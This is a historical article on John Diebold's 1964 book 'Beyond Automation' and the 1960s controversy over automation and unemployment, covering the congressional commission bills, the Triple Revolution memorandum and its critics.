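# John Diebold's "Beyond Automation" (1964) and the 1960s controversy over automation and jobs

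## Diebold, his book and the automation debate of 1964

*Beyond Automation* is a 1964 book by John Diebold, an American management consultant, on the problems that fast technical change creates for managers and society. It came out while Americans were arguing over whether computers and self-regulating machines would put millions of them out of work. That March, a committee of writers, scholars and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution," arguing that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income. In August, Congress created a national commission to study the question, and the commission reported in 1966. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and the public. Interest groups demanded action but disagreed on what it should be, while the Johnson administration turned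 to economists, whose advice sometimes conflicted.

### Diebold and *Beyond Automation*

Diebold (1926–2005) first encountered self-correcting machines as a merchant marine midshipman near the end of the Second World War, when he noticed crude ones in his ship's anti-aircraft controls, according to SNAC's *John Diebold, 1926-2005*. At Harvard Business School he led a team of eight that designed a fully automatic factory for car pistons, and in 1952 he published *Automation*, a book on bringing computers into every part of a business. Two years later he founded a consulting firm. Much of its early work was helping companies choose among the few firms that could write programs for them, and by 1960 it had more than thirty prominent clients, including Boeing, General Electric and Westinghouse. Diebold was the first witness when the Joint Economic Committee of Congress held its first hearings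 on automation in 1955. That year he also publicly debated automation's effect on jobs with Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers. He later testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 20 and November 15, evidently of 1963, as he recalled in a letter in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964).

The IT History Society's *John Theurer Diebold* traces the word "automation" to 1947 and to Del Harder, the vice president of production at Ford. This is the more usual account, though Diebold's admirers often credit him with coining the word in its modern sense. He did a good deal to spread it. He also made his living from the spread of the machines, which gave him an unusually close view of them and a commercial reason to want more of them.

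McGraw-Hill published Diebold's *Beyond Automation* in 1964 with the subtitle "Managerial Problems of an Exploding Technology." Peter Drucker, the best-known management writer of the period, wrote the foreword. The book collects papers and speeches, presumably from about 1957 to 1964, since it later became the first volume in a series of Diebold's papers that starts in 1957. Praeger reissued it in 1970, and libraries catalogue that edition under its 1964 copyright, which suggests a reprint rather than a revision. *Monthly Review* published an unrelated Marxist essay, also titled *Beyond Automation*, by George and Louise Crowley in November 1964.

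### The terms of the argument

People in 1964 did not agree on what automation was. The American Planning Association's *Automation and Urban Planning* records disagreement over its character, speed and effect on employment, but treats it as certain that automatic control systems took over work of the senses and the brain, whereas earlier machines had replaced muscle. People commonly used the word for any replacement of workers by automatic machines, but Diebold used it more specifically for a way of organizing work as a single system.

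Ben Seligman, research director of the Retail Clerks union, explained the technical change to the Senate subcommittee with an example from the machine shop. A semiautomatic machine tool supplied the power, but a skilled machinist still decided how deeply to cut and when to reset the tool. Engineers then connected the tool to a computer and to feedback controls, which measure the results of the work and correct what the machine does next. The machinist used to make those corrections. Seligman also described a line that Western Electric had opened in 1961 to make carbon resistors, small parts that control electric current. The 120-foot line had eight work stations and four inspection stations under computer control, and it made 1,200 resistors an hour. Apart from some watching at the stations, workers only had to lift the package off the end. By his count, manufacturers had 7 general-purpose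 digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later.

How such machines affect the number of jobs depends on productivity, which is the output from an hour of work, and aggregate demand, which is the total spending on goods and services in the economy. When productivity rises, employers need fewer hours of work unless spending rises just as fast. Even if total hours stay the same, the jobs may be different ones in different places.

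*Automation and the State*, an essay in *Commentary*, gave figures for the pessimistic view. Productivity had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947, by about 3 percent from 1947 to 1960, and by 3.6 percent from 1960 to 1963. In a private labor force of 60 million, the latest rate meant that the economy had to create 2.1 million jobs a year to keep unemployment from rising, and another 1.5 million for young people entering the market. Output therefore had to grow by roughly 6 percent a year, and the essay argued that it was growing too slowly. The arithmetic is correct, but the trend is less certain, because three years is a short period and these three included the recovery from a recession, when productivity usually rises quickly. The calculation also doesn't isolate the effect of automation, since it includes every source of higher output per hour, from better roads to better management.

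If unemployment came mainly from too little spending, the remedy was to raise spending, as Congress tried to do with the tax cut of early 1964. A rival diagnosis was structural unemployment, which persists because workers' skills or locations do not match the available jobs. A laid-off coal miner in West Virginia gains little from a programming vacancy in Boston, however much the country spends. On this view, the government should pay for retraining, moving costs and new industry in depressed towns. Both diagnoses can be partly right, but they predict different results from higher spending. It would draw even less skilled workers back into jobs if weak demand was the main problem, but would leave them idle while employers ran short of trained people if the main problem was the mismatch.

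### Jobs and the commission bills in mid-1964

In the middle of 1964, unemployment was a little over 5 percent of the labor force, down from an average of close to 7 percent in 1961. Alarm over automation was growing even as unemployment fell. But the rate was still well above the 4 percent that President Kennedy's economists had set as their interim goal, and it had stayed above that goal through several years of economic growth. Those who feared automation blamed it for the continued unemployment.

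Senators began proposing a commission on automation in 1963. On July 6, 1964, the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, chaired by Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania, met to hear the Secretaries of Commerce and Labor on four competing measures.

| Measure | Introduced | Lead sponsor | Proposed members |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.J. Res. 105 | July 25, 1963 | Jacob Javits | 25, from industry, unions, the universities, the public and the executive branch |
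| S. 2298 | November 8, 1963 | Philip Hart | 14, a mixture of officials, members of Congress and private citizens |
| S. 2427 | January 15, 1964 | Hubert Humphrey | 32, including officials and legislators |
| S. 2623 | March 10, 1964 | Philip Hart | 14, all from outside the government |

They differed in purpose as well as size. Javits's resolution focused on displaced workers and named retraining, relocation, early retirement and interim pay as measures to explore. It also directed the commission to find out how the general level of unemployment related to job losses caused by technology, the question at issue between the demand and structural explanations of unemployment. Hart's first bill aimed to apply new technology, much of it from federal research, to unmet needs in towns and industries, and hardly dealt with displacement. His second bill, which was the President's draft, combined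 the two purposes. It gave the commission until January 1, 1966, to report and set up a committee of federal agencies to advise the members.

In the summer of 1964, the executive branch supported the President's draft. The Bureau of the Budget conceded that poor knowledge of how technological change affected the economy had held back sound policy. The Council of Economic Advisers argued that a mixed body of officials, legislators and citizens suited problems that were already well understood. It thought this problem was not, and that private experts should first "explore and define the nature of the problem."

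Luther Hodges, the Secretary of Commerce, was as worried about too little new technology as about too much. He cited 1958 figures on value added per employee, a rough measure of efficiency. In motor vehicles and parts, it ranged from $6,680 in the less efficient plants to $23,470 in the more efficient ones, with an industry average of $11,960. Hodges raised the question, for the commission to consider, of how much unemployment came from firms that had failed to modernize and gone out of business. He was also concerned about foreign competition. Makers of construction and mining machinery exported 34 percent of their output and, he said, owed those sales to a technical lead that German firms were reducing. His figures show a wide gap between plants, but not how many jobs the less efficient ones had lost.

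The unions supported the same bill for nearly opposite reasons. The executive council of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, said in a submitted statement that "automation is displacing thousands of jobs each week" while the labor force was growing faster. The council complained that the government had spent billions to speed up automation through tax write-offs, investment credits and research subsidies, but had shown little matching concern for the workers. The federation wanted the commission to have a budget of at least $2 million and the power to compel testimony. It gave no source for its "thousands." The claim is plausible as a count of jobs eliminated, since *Commentary*'s figure of 2.1 million a year comes to about 40,000 a week, but that gross count leaves out the jobs created in the same weeks.

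The Office Employes International Union, whose members worked in offices that were then bringing in computers, went further than the federation. Its executive board agreed unanimously that machines were eliminating jobs at a rapidly expanding rate, and it called for a three-party commission with authority to regulate the introduction of equipment that might displace more workers. The board argued that since Washington already regulated the sale of securities, and the states controlled utility prices and supervised banks, employers should not be free to install labor-saving machines without regard to the loss of consumers' purchasing power. The four bills provided for a body that could only study and recommend.

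Seligman objected to leaving the matter to employers and unions. He told the subcommittee that collective bargaining had not coped well with automation in meatpacking, printing, autos, steel or dock work. Severance pay, early retirement and transfers between plants helped workers who were still on the payroll, but did little for someone who had lost a job two years earlier or a school-leaver looking for a first one. This is a stronger point than the weekly job counts because it holds even if the total number of jobs is rising.

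The Chamber of Commerce of the United States, the main business lobby, also supported a study, but with conditions. It wanted management and labor to have five seats each, the commission to be able to request witnesses and documents but not require them, and Congress to cap the commission's funds. The Chamber also wanted to remove "automation" from the title. It wrote that this was "a much-maligned word," which labor officials had called the curse of the country, and proposed "National Commission on Technological and Economic Progress" instead. By then the House had settled on the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Hodges endorsed that title because, he said, firms and workers face the same problems whether change comes from automation or from something broader. Congress kept the name in August.

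Supporters of an inquiry therefore disagreed a good deal about what it would find. The President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy had already split on the point in an earlier report, which the subcommittee reprinted. One member refused to sign, partly because he thought the report's basic assumption about technological advance and unemployment was wrong. He called a shorter workweek, a favorite union remedy, "a confession of defeat," and he feared that a national retraining program would interfere with local programs that fitted the available jobs.

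Some of the scholars the subcommittee consulted doubted how much any commission could learn. Lawrence Williams of Cornell expected that, even with full access to companies' plans, a commission could make only "gross assumptions" about the workers industry would need. He did not think anyone could accurately forecast technology ten years ahead, and he thought a flexible school system that could retrain people for whatever came would be more useful. Emile Benoit of Columbia thought the deadline was too short for problems that would last, and expected the country to need permanent arrangements for making policy on them. In his letter of June 22, Diebold also asked for something more continuous than a single report.

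## Diebold's case for encouraging automation and managing its effects

Diebold had been arguing about automation before Congress for nine years when he asked the Senate in June 1964 for something more lasting than a single report. In a 1960 statement to the Joint Economic Committee, he argued at length that the country should encourage automation. He accepted that some people would lose their jobs to it, but he thought lasting harm would come from a failure to prepare.

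### Automation as a way of organizing work

Diebold used "automation" to mean organizing machines and information as one self-correcting system. Such a system requires feedback, as in the machine tools that Seligman described to the Senate, and a design that covers the whole process at once.

Automation in Diebold's sense means redesigning a whole process rather than mechanizing its existing steps. An engineer who wanted to automate bricklaying could try to build a machine that lays bricks the way a mason does, but it would probably be easier to redesign the wall so that a machine could build it, perhaps without bricks. Similarly, a company would be automating its office if it rearranged the work so that a clerk entered each order once and a computer used it to update the stock list, the bill and the production schedule, but not if it only gave every clerk a faster adding machine.

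Congress heard a much narrower definition in 1955, when a witness close to the word's reputed originator called automation "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes." The subcommittee that held the hearings, under Wright Patman of Texas, defined the word much more broadly in *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), from the Joint Committee on the Economic Report (now the Joint Economic Committee). It included rapid technical advance and better know-how in general. But the subcommittee agreed with Diebold that automation was more than an extension of mechanization, and it thought feedback was the essential new element.

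The expected effect on jobs depends on how automation is defined. If it means only the handling of parts by machine, it displaces the workers who carried them, mostly in large factories. Under Diebold's definition, it can reach any business that processes information, so many more people may lose the work they know. He also expected new kinds of work, because someone has to study the old process, design the new one, write the programs and keep the equipment running.

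Some of the new work came from products that nobody could make by hand, so the workers who made them had not taken over anyone's old job. Patman's subcommittee gave the example of polyethylene, the plastic in squeeze bottles. Making it safely required very high pressures and precise timing, so manufacturers made production almost completely automatic. Color television depended on machines to place hundreds of thousands of colored dots on the face of a picture tube.

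The subcommittee was cautious about how many jobs this would create. It pointed out that companies in the newest industries tended to build highly automated plants from the start, and warned against counting on those industries to absorb everyone whom older ones let go. It was more hopeful about the television repairmen, garage mechanics and salesmen whose work depends on mass-produced goods, but it had no count of them to compare with the losses. Diebold's definition gives good reasons to expect both gains and losses, but no way to tell which will be larger.

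### Who or what causes unemployment

At the same 1955 hearings, Reuther gave a fair example of job loss, an automatic line for engine blocks on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. According to Time's *Automation*, he warned that without planning the country would drift into mass unemployment.

In the 1960 statement, Diebold answered that automation "does not 'cause' anything" and that people cause its effects by acting or failing to act. Taken literally, this is wrong, since those 76 jobs disappeared because the company installed the line. The claim makes more sense if it is about what happens to the 76 workers afterward. That depends on whether the company is expanding, whether other employers nearby are hiring, and whether anyone will teach the workers a different trade.

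Farming shows why the distinction matters. In January 1962 the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy reported that more than 1.6 million workers, a fifth of the total, had left the farms since 1950 while farm output rose by 28 percent. So output per farm worker must have risen by about 60 percent in little more than a decade, faster than almost anything people feared from computers. The committee counted the movement off the farms among the things that complicated unemployment. Some of those who left found work in the cities and others didn't, and mechanization alone can't explain the difference.

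The committee had come close to Diebold's view. Its members rejected the assumption that continuing unemployment was an inherent consequence of automation and blamed serious displacement problems on a failure to foresee and provide for them. All but two of the voting members, who came from both unions and management, approved the report, which the U.S. Senate subcommittee reprinted in 1964.

A weakness of this argument, though, is that if unemployment persists after a wave of automation, its defenders can always say that the response was inadequate. To make the claim testable, Diebold would have needed to say what response would be enough and roughly what it would cost. The claim also applies to employers, which he may not have wanted. They decide when to install machines, so someone who accepts that people cause unemployment could still ask Washington to regulate those decisions, as the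 office workers' union did.

Diebold concluded that the public's fear was misdirected. He attributed high unemployment among the unskilled, which others blamed on machines, to a failure of education and training. The advisory committee's figures were consistent with his view. The number of skilled technical and professional workers had grown by 58 percent during the 1950s. Yet the Department of Labor projected that, unless fewer students dropped out, some 7 million of the young people joining the labor force in the 1960s would not have finished high school, including more than 2 million who would not have finished grade school.

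These figures would look the same if the main problem were a shortage of jobs. When many people apply for each opening, an employer can ask for a diploma even if the work does not require one, and people with the least schooling wait longest. The 1966 Commission later favored an explanation of this kind. The advisory committee also listed discrimination by age, sex, race and creed as a separate cause of unemployment, and training does little to help people whom employers reject for being Black or over fifty.

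In 1960 Diebold acknowledged that companies had adopted automation more slowly than he had forecast, mainly for human rather than technical reasons. This fits his definition of automation, because a company can buy a computer in a few months but needs far longer to reorganize around it. In the 1950s, few people knew how to write the programs either.

The delay helped workers whose jobs were at risk in 1960, but it weakens the case against worrying about automation. If there had yet been little automation in Diebold's full sense, its modest effects didn't show much about what would happen when the rest arrived. Patman's subcommittee had made a similar point five years earlier, warning that research and investment take a long time to show results and that public policy should look at least three to five years ahead.

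### From no new law to a national policy

In 1955 Diebold did not think automation called for major new legislation. Patman's subcommittee also saw no need for "broad-gage economic legislation," because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the federal government to promoting high employment. It thought the most important thing was to keep the economy prosperous, so that people who lost one job could find another. It also wanted employers to treat retraining and displacement as costs of the new machines, to be set against the savings. It urged better education, more help from the public employment service for middle-aged workers, and better statistics on productivity and occupations.

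The position was easier to hold in a boom year. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report had warned the committee that a serious recession could greatly magnify the pains of adjustment. Recessions began in 1957 and 1960.

By then Diebold wanted a national policy on automation, with two programs. One would study automation's effects, to supply the facts that everyone lacked. The other was a set of measures to restart economic growth where it had stalled. The recessions may well have helped to change his mind, since the second program deals with cases where general prosperity has not had the expected effect.

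Such a program would have to deal with places like Altoona, Pennsylvania, a railroad town where Patman's subcommittee named the change from steam to diesel locomotives as one reason for persistent unemployment. The subcommittee had also heard that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana. A locomotive mechanic in Altoona may be unable to move because nobody wants to buy his house, and retraining him is not much use if there are no employers in town. Restarting growth there would give him somewhere to work without reversing the switch to diesel.

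Diebold did not see this as a job for Washington alone. He wanted business, communities and unions to share it. The advisory committee's report of 1962 gives an idea of how they might have divided the work:

| Who would act | What the advisory committee recommended |
|---|---|
| Employers | Give workers early notice, and time changes so that growth, retirements and resignations absorb most of the job losses |
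| Unions | Adapt seniority rules so that workers can move, while protecting the rights they have earned |
| Federal agencies | Collect and publish information on present and future job openings |
| State and local governments, with federal help | Build needed public projects where unemployment is concentrated |

The committee also proposed public money to move unemployed workers to areas with continuing jobs, and living allowances for displaced workers who retrained. In a footnote, the union members (Reuther, George Meany of the AFL-CIO and three others) warned that if unemployment did not fall substantially soon, they would have to seek a shorter workweek through bargaining and legislation.

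### The letter of June 1964

Diebold made two appearances in the fall of 1963, the second on the day the U.S. Senate subcommittee opened its hearings on an automation commission. The following summer the subcommittee's counsel asked him to comment on the newer bills from Humphrey and Hart, and he summarized his "continuing view" in three points.

Diebold wrote that policy on automation had to consider all its social consequences and should include action by private bodies as well as by Congress and the executive branch. He argued that such action could help in the end only if the country encouraged technological change while guiding the social response to it. He also insisted that neither government nor private action could be "on a one-shot basis."

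Most of Diebold's detailed comments were on Humphrey's bill. He liked that it opened with a positive statement of the need for technological progress, and he suggested that legislators, and possibly executive officials, should sit on the commission by virtue of their office. He seems to have cared most about what would happen after the commission finished. He noted that all the bills called for a final report, and thought there should perhaps be "more continuing, broadly based guidance" than the President's labor-management committee could give. He also praised a provision in another bill, from Javits and Senator John Cooper, to support local, regional and industry-wide committees. Humphrey's commission might do something similar, he wrote, if it could have a more long-term status.

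The local committees would have suited Diebold's argument. If the outcome of automation depends on how people respond, then much of it depends on people in particular towns and industries, whom fourteen experts in Washington cannot easily direct. Congress nonetheless chose a temporary national commission. Diebold continued to take part in the public discussion and is listed as a contributor to *The Social Impact of Cybernetics* (Dechert, 1966), a collection of papers from a symposium held in Washington in November 1964.

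### How well the case stands up

Diebold's views suited his consulting business. He defined automation as the reorganization of a whole company, which was also the work he sold to clients. Even his admission that adoption had been slow for human reasons could help advertise his services, since companies hire consultants to deal with such problems.

But some of his requests did not obviously help him or his clients. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to limit the commission, while Diebold asked for a longer-lasting body that would keep watch. He also publicly admitted that his forecast had been wrong. His business interest is a good reason to check his claims, especially that the country needed to encourage automation, but it does not show that they were false.

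A more serious difficulty is that Diebold said in 1960 that no solid body of facts on automation's effects existed, yet he judged the fear of it misdirected. His best reply would be that he was saying where people should direct their concern. One can know that a laid-off worker's prospects depend on training and local hiring without knowing how many such workers there are. The lack of facts also weakened the case of those who predicted disaster. In early 1965 the Detroit Free Press found no reliable figures behind the claim that full employment was over.

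Without knowing how many workers automation displaced, Diebold could reasonably say that the alarm was unproven, but he could not show that it was mistaken. The success of his policy also depended heavily on that number. Retraining and relocation might cope with fifty thousand people a year and be overwhelmed by two million. If the country encouraged automation before the study was done, it would risk displacing more workers than it could manage.

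Diebold could answer that holding back automation also carried a risk. The advisory committee thought that failing to advance technologically would cause much more serious unemployment than the country then faced, partly because American firms had to compete with foreign ones. This is plausible for an exporter of mining machinery but less so for a telephone exchange or an insurance office, which had little foreign competition. The committee did not quantify the risk of automating or of holding back.

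Technology probably did not lack encouragement, either. Seligman told the Senate subcommittee that the country had spent $16 billion on research and development in 1962–63, and that the federal government had paid two-thirds of it, or nearly $11 billion. Most of the money went to aircraft, missiles, electronics, chemicals and machinery, so only part of it can have advanced automation in ordinary industry. Still, Washington was already paying heavily for new technology but lacked the other half of Diebold's program, managing the effects of automation. Diebold had asked for both together because he thought encouragement would do good only if those effects were managed.

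Seligman also doubted that growth would bring the right people back to work. He wrote in Commentary that national output had recently grown by as much as 6 percent a year, yet no new jobs had appeared for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. Job losses were concentrated in mature industries such as autos, steel, food processing and clothing, which were unlikely to sell enough extra goods to take the workers back. He cited an official estimate that manufacturing had lost over a million jobs between 1953 and 1959.

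"No new jobs" is too strong, because unemployment fell noticeably between 1961 and the middle of 1964. The manufacturing figure also starts from 1953, when factories were still busy with orders for the Korean War. Diebold's argument did not depend on the steel industry rehiring its workers, since he expected new kinds of work to appear elsewhere. But Seligman's point about who gets the new work is harder to answer. A fifty-year-old packinghouse worker with eight years of schooling is unlikely to become a programmer, even after a good course. Better schools would help his children. In the 1964 letter Diebold asked for measures to reduce the harm to individuals, but he did not name one for a man like this.

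Diebold's request for a lasting body holds up best, because the facts he wanted remained unavailable for years. In 1955 Patman's subcommittee asked for better statistics and promised to review the subject regularly. Five years later Diebold still found no solid body of evidence. In 1962 the President's advisory committee wrote that the available data made it impossible to separate unemployment due to automation from other unemployment. When the new Commission held its first formal meeting in early 1965, with $800,000 to spend, one of its members, the sociologist Daniel Bell, told the Free Press, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it."

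## The Triple Revolution memorandum and the case for alarm

While Diebold was asking for facts about automation, another group of Americans thought they knew enough about it to demand a new way of distributing income. They sent their memorandum, "The Triple Revolution," to President Johnson on March 22, 1964, with copies to congressional leaders and the Secretary of Labor. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) later published it as a pamphlet. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, three men prepared the text: W. H. Ferry, a vice president of the Fund for the Republic; Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*; and the economist Robert Theobald.

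Thirty-five people signed the memorandum, though accounts of the number differ. The pamphlet lists 34 names at the end, and David Bazelon appears only among the 26 under the covering letter. A critic in *Modern Age*, a conservative journal, gave 34 in one place and 32 in another. The signers included the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, the socialist leader Norman Thomas, the young Students for a Democratic Society leaders Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, and Michael Harrington, who had written *The Other America*. Ben Seligman signed too, as did the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who added that he did not entirely agree.

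The signatories believed that three revolutions were under way at once. New weapons could destroy civilization but could no longer win a war. People around the world were demanding full human rights, and the American civil rights movement was part of that demand. Most of the memorandum is about the third revolution, "cybernation," the joining of computers to automatic, self-regulating machines.

Donald Michael introduced the word "cybernation" in a 1962 pamphlet, according to Bassett and Roberts's *Automation Now and Then* (2019). In *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964), Theobald explained that he preferred it to "automation" because automation meant a fixed line of machines, fast but inflexible, that took in a block of metal and turned out a finished engine block. Cybernation put a computer in control, so the machines could do many different jobs. Diebold did not count fixed lines as automation.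 His examples of automation, Bassett and Roberts recount, were oil refineries and office computing. He and Theobald had much the same technology in mind, under different names, but expected different things from it.

### How abundance could leave people poor

"The Triple Revolution" argued that computer-controlled machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labor, but that most Americans could buy those goods only if they had a job. People who lost their jobs to machines had to live on unemployment insurance or relief, and they bought little. Companies therefore produced less, and other workers lost their jobs too. According to the memorandum, this left the country with idle factories and poor people at the same time. The signatories called the link between income and jobs the "main brake" on what the machines could produce.

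An economist who favored the 1964 tax cut could accept much of this, but would have expected that more spending would bring the jobs back. The signatories disagreed, because they thought machines were improving too fast for many people to keep up and would take much of the new work too. They admitted that the country needed more schools, parks, houses and clean water, but thought the existing system had no adequate way to turn those needs into spending.

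The revolution in weapons added to the threat to jobs. Military and space spending took 10 percent of national output and, by the signatories' estimate, employed 6 to 8 million people directly and at least as many indirectly. They expected this source of jobs to shrink as the public came to see war as futile, and Johnson had already ordered some cuts.

Black workers had the most to lose. Their unemployment rate was regularly more than twice that of whites, whatever their education or occupation. The signatories argued that the civil rights movement was demanding entry to a system of work and wages that was disappearing even for white workers, and they called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax." Bayard Rustin, who signed the memorandum, had helped organize the 1963 March on Washington, which demanded jobs as well as freedom. Theobald concluded that the civil rights and labor movements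 should campaign together for all poor people, even if they lost some supporters.

### The evidence in the memorandum

The signatories dated the first visible surge of cybernation to 1960, citing the same recent rise in productivity that Commentary cited. They estimated that national output had to rise by $30 billion a year just to keep unemployment from growing, and by another $40 to $60 billion to reduce it to an acceptable level. A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced.

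Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent during the 1960s, and it was about 15 percent among teenagers and 30 percent among Black teenagers. The signatories thought these figures were too low because they left out people who had stopped looking for work. Nearly 4 percent of the labor force had also wanted full-time work in 1962 but found only part-time jobs. The signatories put the number of people who wanted work but had none at more than 8 million, twice the official count.

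The point about hidden unemployment holds whatever caused the joblessness. The evidence that cybernation was the cause is weaker. The rise in productivity may partly reflect the recovery from recession. The signatories also reported that the poorest fifth of the population received 4.9 percent of all income in 1944 and 4.7 percent in 1963. That is a very small change over nineteen years, most of them before the surge they were describing.

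Theobald attributed the fall in official unemployment by mid-1964 mainly to people giving up looking for work. In an essay quoted in The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History*, he had also written that "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would keep unemployment from rising. Contrary to his prediction, the rate fell below 5 percent in 1965 for the first time since 1957. Some people had surely given up looking, but employment was also growing.

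### Income as a right, and a program for the transition

"The Triple Revolution" asked the government to guarantee every person and family "an adequate income as a matter of right," whether or not they worked. This income would replace unemployment insurance, relief and other welfare programs. The memorandum did not set an amount or estimate the cost. Theobald wanted the right written into the Constitution so that no agency could suspend or reduce the payments. He also proposed a salary for students, perhaps from the age of fourteen, because he regarded studying as work.

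They did not expect the economy of abundance to arrive overnight, so they added nine proposals for the transition:

| Area | What the signatories proposed |
|---|---|
| Education | Federal programs to train 100,000 more teachers a year |
| Public works | At least $2 billion a year, preferably for distressed areas |
| Housing | 700,000 to 1 million low-cost units a year |
| Transport | Rapid transit within and between cities |
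| Power | Cheap public electricity from coal in distressed areas |
| Military bases | Conversion of obsolete bases to schools or community use |
| Taxes | Redistribution of income, partly through an excess profits tax |
| Unions | Bargaining for the unemployed as well as for members |
| Regulation | Licensing to control the speed and direction of cybernation |

The public works would have been far too small for the problem as the signatories described it. They expected each $1 billion to create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so $2 billion would employ at most 5 percent of their 8 million. They acknowledged that such projects were unlikely to produce full employment. Theobald and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker, added in a footnote that they expected machines to fill any new conventional jobs, and that they thought the proposals suited the old economy of scarcity better than the move to abundance.

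Much of this program overlapped with what Diebold wanted. He too favored encouraging the new technology, improving education, promoting new growth in depressed areas, and continuing to study automation's effects. The signatories wanted public planning agencies to collect data on those effects at different rates of innovation, and they complained, much as he did, that existing measures were disconnected. But Diebold had not proposed an income without work, and a power to license the machines went well beyond his idea of guiding society's response to them. Licensing was also hard to reconcile with the signatories' wish to speed up cybernation.

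### Seligman's count of the new jobs

The best evidence for the signatories' doubts about private employment came from a table in the government's 1964 Manpower Report. Optimists cited the report because it showed that the country had added 4.3 million nonfarm jobs between 1957 and 1963. Seligman, writing in Commentary, broke down where they had come from. The numbers of jobs below follow from his percentages:

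| Source of the new jobs | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local government employment | 46% | 1,980,000 |
| Government purchases | 19% | 820,000 |
| Nonprofit institutions | 16% | 690,000 |
| Part-time jobs from private demand | 14% | 600,000 |
| Full-time jobs from industry's own efforts | 5% | 215,000 |

Government and nonprofit employers therefore supplied 62 percent of the growth, and government purchases accounted for another 19 percent. Private demand had created very few full-time jobs in six years. Seligman then overstated the case by writing that 200,000 jobs a year had been lost. His table shows a gain of about 200,000 over the whole period.

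The table shows that jobs appeared when governments spent money, as the demand economists would have predicted. Seligman pointed out, though, that a factory worker could reasonably take little comfort from an opening for a teacher. The table doesn't show why private hiring was so weak. Machines may have been doing the work, or customers may have been spending too little.

He also cited discouraging figures on retraining, which mattered for Diebold's approach. Of 65,000 unemployed people who enrolled in federal courses, 27,500 received training in 1963, and 17,000 of them used it. Congress had hoped for 400,000 retrained workers in three years. Employers often gave too little notice for anyone to prepare. When Studebaker closed its car plant in South Bend in December 1963, it gave a week's notice to 7,000 workers, more than 7 percent of the city's work force.

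In *Commentary*, Seligman proposed public works for several million people with few skills and an income for the million or more who would probably never work again, a more modest plan than the memorandum's universal guarantee. He also praised Sweden, where unemployment was 1.5 percent, for paying displaced workers to move and financing construction in towns with high unemployment. But Sweden's success is better evidence that such measures work than that jobs were running out.

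### Replies from the White House, the right and the left

Lee White, an assistant special counsel to the President, answered Ferry on April 6, 1964. He listed the War on Poverty, a new committee on the economic effects of disarmament, and the proposed commission on technological change, and promised that officials would give the memorandum "thoughtful consideration." In their covering letter, the signatories had already praised the antipoverty effort and the new commissions but explained why they expected such measures to fall short. White did not address that argument or mention the guaranteed income.

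The press paid more attention to the income proposal, and much of the comment was hostile. The *Chicago Tribune* titled its editorial "The More Abundant Hell." CESJ (2012), a group that promotes wider ownership of capital, reproduces an editorial from the time that called the proposal an "abrupt leap into socialism."

Robert Cunningham, a philosopher at the University of San Francisco, made a more careful conservative case in Modern Age. He argued that if the average family's income rose from $7,000 to $50,000, people would still want things they could not afford, so there would still be paid work to do. He imagined 50 million robots working in factories and offices for free. Goods would become cheaper and displaced workers would face a huge and painful search for new jobs, but he saw no reason for permanent unemployment. He added that real machines were expensive, citing an estimate by the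 economist Yale Brozen that automating American manufacturing as fully as possible would cost $2.5 trillion and, at the pace of the time, take two centuries.

Cunningham's robots show that displacement need not reduce the total number of jobs, but not that the new jobs would pay enough to live on. He himself cited an argument that minimum wages and union rates kept some people from accepting pay low enough to get hired. A worker who can find a job only at a very low wage still has an income problem. Cunningham accepted a version of this point. He saw merit in a guaranteed income for people who were both poor and unemployable, and he favored Milton Friedman's negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose incomes fall below a set level.

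George and Louise Crowley, writing from the left, accepted the signatories' analysis but not their faith in planning. They argued that planners in a capitalist country would serve capitalists, and that reforms would only make the population easier to control. They also opposed creating jobs, because it would delay a society without compulsory work while doing little for the poor. They wanted people to receive an income instead, and thought capitalists might agree to pay it for the sake of social peace, though the government they distrusted would then decide how much people received.

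### Daniel Bell's case against the memorandum

Daniel Bell was already on the Commission when he attacked the memorandum in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He rejected the claim that cybernation's economic effects differed fundamentally from those of earlier mechanization. He thought nobody could prove that technological change was accelerating, and he blamed unemployment on slow economic growth since 1957. A Labor Department study of 36 large industries had found that only 14 might use computers to control production in the next decade, and eight of those were already highly mechanized. In ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees, computers had displaced 1,628 people over three years, and no more than 2 percent of those had lost their jobs.

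Bell's federal example shows that a growing employer can absorb new machines without many layoffs. It is weaker evidence about a shrinking industry, as he recognized in the case of printers. Michael, whose book Bell had criticized, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that national averages would hide the early effects of cybernation, and that serious unemployment could come long before industry was fully automated. That possibility also makes Brozen's two centuries less reassuring. But Michael's argument about averages left him without figures to show that the damage had begun.

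Bell answered him in The New York Review of Books with an example from Herbert Simon, who studied computers and decision-making. Suppose computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. Employers will then use fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand employees, even though computers are faster at both tasks. The total number of jobs depends on demand. Bell pointed out that West Germany, Japan and several other countries had kept full employment for ten years without a war. Their record is the strongest evidence against the memorandum, because they were adopting new machines too.

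Bell also criticized Diebold in the August review. He attributed the idea of accelerating technological change to Diebold's *Beyond Automation* as well, and called the book's price "a disgrace" for 216 "overblown pages." No direct exchange between Diebold and the memorandum's signatories is known, although he and Seligman both gave their views to the same Senate subcommittee.

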